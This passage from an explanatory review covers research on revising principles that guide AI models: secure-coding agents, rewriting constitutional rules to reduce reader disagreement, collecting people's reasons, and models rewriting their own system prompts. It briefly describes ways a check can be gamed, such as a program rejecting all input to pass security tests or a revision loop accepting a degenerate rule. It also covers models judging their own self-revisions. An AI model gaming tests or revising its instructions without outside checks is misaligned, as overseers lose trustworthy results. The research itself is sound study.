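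The corrections had almost no lasting effect. In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts at later tasks, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Keeping the correction in the same conversation reduced the rate from 36.7% to 13.9% on variants of the original task, but didn't help with other tasks prone to the same type of flaw. The agents generalized from a verdict on one case only to very similar cases.

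Published principles didn't solve the problem either. Giving the agents all 218 principles from a standard guide to secure coding left the rate at 24.2%, and giving them only the relevant ones left it at 23.3%. Neither result was clearly better than no guidance. When the researchers restated the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand, the rate fell to 16.7%. The guide already contained the knowledge, but the agents didn't recognise where it applied. A privacy principle could fail in the same way if an assistant knows it must avoid foreseeable harm but doesn't notice that a former partner's request raises the issue.

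Guo and colleagues then built a loop that revises the principles after failures. It starts from the published text and has the agent attempt a set of training tasks. For each failure, it tries to identify whether a principle was missing, unread, misapplied or applied too strictly. It then drafts a revision that states where the principle applies, what must hold there and what must remain allowed, without mentioning details of the training tasks. The loop keeps the revision only if new attempts show that it helps.

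A program that rejects all input may pass every security test, so the loop also requires that the agent's programs work about as often as before. This is like checking a privacy principle for both wrong disclosures and wrong refusals.

On families of tasks the loop had never used, the share of working programs that passed the security tests rose from about 80% to between 97.1% and 98.5%, depending on the agent. Repeated flaws in the later tasks fell to 11.5% of attempts. This is the strongest evidence of success on new cases among the trials that revise written principles.

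The loop could succeed because it had trustworthy verdicts from security tests, which run the program and show whether a particular attack works. These tests give no information about attacks they don't cover, and moral principles have no comparable tests. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes a related loop that also depends on known answers. In it, a model compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, looks for principles that were missing, vague or misapplied, and proposes edits to its instructions.

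### Rewriting principles until readers agree

A loop can check whether readers interpret a principle in the same way even when the right answers aren't known. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and asked five language models whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

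The researchers then tried to rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. They simulated twelve readers by telling one model to apply twelve strategies adapted from legal interpretation. For example, a narrow reading keeps to the text, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. If a share $p$ of the readers say that a response complies, the disagreement is

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenter among the twelve gives about 0.41.

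He and colleagues chose the five rules with the most disagreement and rewrote them in two ways. In the first, they gave a model conversations that had divided the readers, and it generated ten rewrites in each round. The loop kept the rewrite with the least disagreement and stopped when a round lowered the average disagreement by less than 0.01. In the second, they trained a model to write revisions, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original wording. The table abbreviates the best revisions and gives their average disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

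| Original: the response must ... | Before | Revised: the response must ... | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
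| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The first row suggests how such a small edit can have a large effect. A cake recipe doesn't discourage torture, so a literal reader might say it breaks the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would say it complies. Under the revised wording, both can agree that it complies.

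But the revision also changes the verdict on other cases. Suppose a user asks how a regime used torture, and the assistant gives an account that neither condemns nor condones it. The original rule arguably forbids this answer, and the revised one permits it. That is an improvement only if the answer should be permitted, which agreement among readers can't show. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

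As a safeguard, they asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning. The revisions in the table passed, but those from the first method did not. One of the failed revisions replaced the rule about long-term risks with a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so a loop that tests only for agreement can accept this rule.

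Agreement extended to new conversations that were not used for the rewriting. However, the same twelve simulated readers guided the revisions and judged the results, so a different model might read the new wording differently.

A developer can also leave the text unchanged and tell every reader how to interpret it. When He and colleagues gave their five models the same interpretive strategy, the models generally disagreed less, but the effect depended on the rule. For a rule about showing a desire only for humanity's benefit, all but one of the twelve strategies caused more disagreement than they removed.

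### Asking people for reasons as well as verdicts

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, went back to people for evidence. They drew up principles once rather than revising them in a loop, but their work is relevant to what a loop should collect. In one example, a user wrote a sentence containing two nonsense words. A person preferred the response that said which words it didn't understand and asked for more context over the one that asked the user to rephrase in English.

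That verdict fits both a principle favouring detailed answers and one favouring a welcoming tone. The person's written explanation was that the first response seemed dismissive, which points to tone. A learner with only the verdict would need another case to tell the two principles apart, such as a choice between a short, friendly response and a long, cold one.

Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such reasons into principles, and added others from people's general statements about how AI should behave. They included these statements because people comment mainly on what goes wrong in the conversations they see. If a model already refuses dangerous requests, few people will ask for a principle about them. A loop driven by complaints would also miss such principles, which may matter when the developer trains a different model.

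Survey participants preferred the resulting list of principles to one that a model had inferred from verdicts alone. The survey measured approval, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons, because the preferred list also drew on the general statements. Models trained on the two lists scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

### Revision without outside verdicts

A model can also revise its own principles with nobody to tell it whether a change is right. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. There were 54 runs, nine for each model. In some runs the model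 had no assigned goal, and in others it was asked to make itself happier or better.

Whether revision ended depended mainly on the model. In every run, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually declared that they had finished, and Opus usually did so within three versions. GPT-4o finished in only one of nine runs. Stroganov normally stopped a run after 20 versions but let one GPT-4o run continue to 101. The goal made less difference overall, although Grok-4 tended not to finish when asked to improve itself and tended to finish under the other two instructions.

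Prompts from all six models expressed honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values lasted through more than 100 revisions even as the wording changed. But the analysis covers only what the prompts contained, and a model may not behave as its prompt describes.

In exact learning, revision ends when the oracle confirms that the rule is correct. Here, the same model wrote the prompt, judged it and decided when to stop. There was no target to reach, and one model stopped after a few versions while another continued past 100. If a developer lets a model decide when to stop revising a set of principles, the stopping point may therefore depend more on the model than on the principles.
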